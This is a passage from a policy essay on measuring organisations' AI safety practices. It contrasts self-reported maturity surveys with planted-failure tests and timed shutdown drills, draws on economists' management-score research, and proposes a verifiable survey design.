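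Public databases have a different version of the problem, because they mostly contain failures that outsiders noticed. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest. Companies presumably catch many more failures than this themselves, but those they fix quietly seldom reach a public database.

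Mumtaz and colleagues also checked the reports for evidence of the post-release monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the others. They call internal monitoring a strong indicator of better compliance, but warn that the organisations that detected incidents internally may already have been better run.

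A more basic flaw in the comparison is that part of the gap is true by definition. The study used the way an incident was detected as one of the signs of compliance, so an incident that internal monitoring caught was more likely to be coded as compliant. The study also has no maturity scores and no organisations without incidents, so it can't show whether monitoring prevents harm.

Companies can also lower their incident count by defining "incident" more narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that inconsistent definitions and reporting limit comparisons between incidents.

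### Outcomes that are harder to distort

One way round the problem is to measure the detection rate directly. A tester plants harmless failures in a company's systems without warning the staff, then counts how many the staff find. For example, the tester might set up a chatbot to reveal fake customer records. If the staff find 8 out of 10 planted failures, the detection rate is about 80%, so 16 reports of real failures would suggest that there were about 20 in total.

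Planting ten failures gives only a rough estimate. If a company finds 8 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%, so the total number of real failures could be between 16 and 36. If it finds only 1 in 10, the estimate of the total is practically worthless, and the useful result is the low detection rate itself. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make every company look better than it is.

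The time taken to detect a failure is another good measure, provided that testers plant the failures themselves, so that they know when each one started and can count those that nobody found. If the measure uses real failures, a company that notices only the most obvious ones, but does so immediately, will have an excellent average.

Time to halt is even easier to measure. An assessor can ask staff to stop a system and time how long it takes. For the company whose chatbot was leaking customers' details, this test would have been more informative than its maturity score. Some systems can't safely be stopped abruptly, though. In a hospital, the assessor should time how long staff take to switch to a working manual procedure.

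These measures capture harm only indirectly, since a company could find every planted failure within a minute and still release a badly designed system. But they are much more closely related to harm than whether the company has a committee, and a company can't improve its result by not looking for problems.

Older fields have faced the same counting problem. When a software team starts reviewing its code, it finds more defects, so the defects that customers find after release are a fairer test of the team's process. A factory where workers trust their managers may record more minor injuries than one where workers fear blame, so safety researchers who compare questionnaire results with accidents get a better measure from serious injuries, which are harder to hide. Both lessons apply to AI where the harm is visible, but they help less with unfair decisions or leaked data, because the people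 affected may never find out.

### How economists tested management scores

Researchers studying ordinary management solved several of the problems that AI surveys face now. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They rated 18 practices from 1 to 5 using a scoring tool from McKinsey, but took no money from McKinsey and excluded its clients.

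Trained interviewers telephoned plant managers for about 50 minutes and asked open questions, such as how they promoted their employees, with follow-up questions about real examples. The interviewers scored the managers rather than asking them to rate themselves. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firm's finances. *International data on measuring management practices* contrasts this method with closed questionnaires, which offer a list of answers such as "yes" or "no". Nearly all the AI surveys use closed questions.

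Bloom and Van Reenen chose to interview plant managers because these managers were senior enough to have an overview but still close to daily operations. The equivalent for AI would be the person who runs a particular system, but most of the surveys are of top executives.

The researchers then checked how reliable the scores were. Bloom, Genakos and colleagues (2012), in *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, describe the results after the project had grown to about 10,000 organisations:

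| Check | Sample | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| A second person listens to the same interview | Nearly three-quarters of interviews | 0.89 |
| A different interviewer questions another manager at the firm | 222 firms | 0.51 |
| A researcher visits the site | 23 firms | 0.89 |

The drop from 0.89 to 0.51 partly reflects real differences between plants. (The same check at 64 firms in the original study gave 0.73.) The rest of the drop is error, which can hide a real relationship. If the true correlation between practice and safety were 0.4, the observed correlation would be only about 0.29 at a reliability of 0.51, because such errors multiply the correlation by the square root of the reliability. No AI maturity survey discussed here has published a comparable check with a second respondent, so their scores could be noisier than this.

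Finally, the researchers compared the scores with company accounts, which didn't come from the managers they interviewed. In the first study, they also found that badly managed firms were more likely to go out of business in the year after the interviews. Only eight firms went bankrupt, so this is weak evidence, but the design is right because the researchers scored the firms first and then checked the scores against a later outcome that was recorded independently.

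The later study shows how much of a link can disappear when researchers rule out other explanations. These are the differences in sales per employee that go with a one-point higher management score:

| Comparison | Difference in sales per employee |
|---|---|
| Between all firms | 69% |
| Between firms in the same country and industry, adjusted for equipment, education and other factors | About 26% |
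| Within the same firm over time | About 5% |

Bloom and colleagues point out that measurement error affects changes within a firm more than differences between firms, so the 5% may be too low. Even so, most of the 69% had little to do with the direct effect of better management. McKinsey's comparison of big and small spenders is the same kind of comparison as the one that produced the 69%.

Experiments gave better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers helped randomly chosen firms adopt the practices, and their profits rose compared with those of firms that got no help. PEDL (2017), a research programme on businesses in poor countries, estimates that the typical firm gained $325,000 in the first year. A similar experiment with AI safety practices is feasible. A regulator or insurer could pay for monitoring at a randomly chosen half of the organisations that volunteer, then test all of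 them a year later with planted failures.

Although the methods carry over well to AI, the findings don't. Every firm has sales figures, but no firm's accounts record the harm its AI has done. The closest parallel is in hospitals, where the researchers found that better management scores went with better patient outcomes, such as higher survival after a heart attack. Experienced consultants chose all 18 management practices, yet only 13 were individually clearly linked to productivity. Some of the practices that AI surveys reward will probably also turn out to have no clear link to safety.

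### When a score wins contracts

Bloom and Van Reenen could hide the scoring from companies because no decisions depended on the scores. Once a government buyer or regulator uses a score, companies will want to know how it works and will have good reason to raise it in the easiest way they can.

Many US defence contractors already have to report a score for how far they meet a set of 110 cybersecurity requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, but it didn't correct the official record until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

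This case shows how large such errors can be when nobody checks, though one case can't show how common they are. The problem is likely to be worse for AI, because it is much easier to tell whether a company uses multi-factor authentication than whether its oversight of AI is "comprehensive".

Companies can also raise a score without saying anything false. They can write new policies, run the shutdown drill on their simplest chatbot or, under the scoring rules of the Stanford and Accenture survey, name fewer risks. A buyer who prefers suppliers with few reported incidents would choose Company B over Company A and give every other supplier a reason to monitor less.

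Buyers and regulators should require a few safety practices that they can test on systems they choose, rather than reward a self-reported total score. A company that rehearses for an unannounced shutdown test until it always passes has become better at shutting systems down.

### A survey that could test the link

A better survey would ask very few questions, each about something that leaves a record. These five would be a reasonable start:

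| Question | Evidence to request | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| When did you last stop a live AI system as a drill, and how long did it take? | The log, with times | Choose another system and ask for a drill |
| How did you find out about your last three failures? | Incident records | Compare them with customer complaints |
| What did your last test before a release find, and what did you change? | The test report and the record of changes | Ask the engineer who made the changes |
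| Who can order a shutdown at three in the morning? | The duty rota | Telephone that person at three in the morning |
| Which AI systems are you running? | The inventory | Visit one department and look for systems that aren't on it |

Interviewers should put these as open questions to someone who runs the systems and accept "I don't know" as an answer. Bloom and colleagues' interviews cost about $150 each in 2012, including overheads, so 1,000 interviews would cost $300,000 even at twice that price.

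Checking a random sample of organisations is enough to correct the overall result, and it costs far less than checking all of them. Suppose 60% of 1,000 organisations say they have held a shutdown drill. Assessors visit 60 of those 600, chosen at random, and can confirm the drill at 30. The true share is then about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly eight points, assuming that organisations that deny having held a drill are telling the truth. The correction can't identify which of the unvisited organisations exaggerated.

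Every organisation would have to agree to a possible visit before it answers, and the organisers would have to wait until the answers are in to choose whom to visit. Some organisations will refuse, probably including many with something to hide, so the organisers should publish how many refused in each industry and size group. The prospect of a visit should also make those that agree answer more honestly.

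The last step is to release the raw answers without names, along with the results of the visits. Bloom and colleagues put an anonymised version of their data online and let approved researchers use the full version in secure US government facilities. Outsiders could then try different weights, drop questions that predict nothing and compare companies of the same size. Removing names wouldn't work for frontier developers, because there are so few that anyone could guess which was which. They would have to agree to be named.

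If the organisers kept a private record of the names, they could return a year later, plant failures and time each organisation's response. They could also collect complaints and regulators' findings from outside each organisation, then check whether the organisations with the best answers had the best results.
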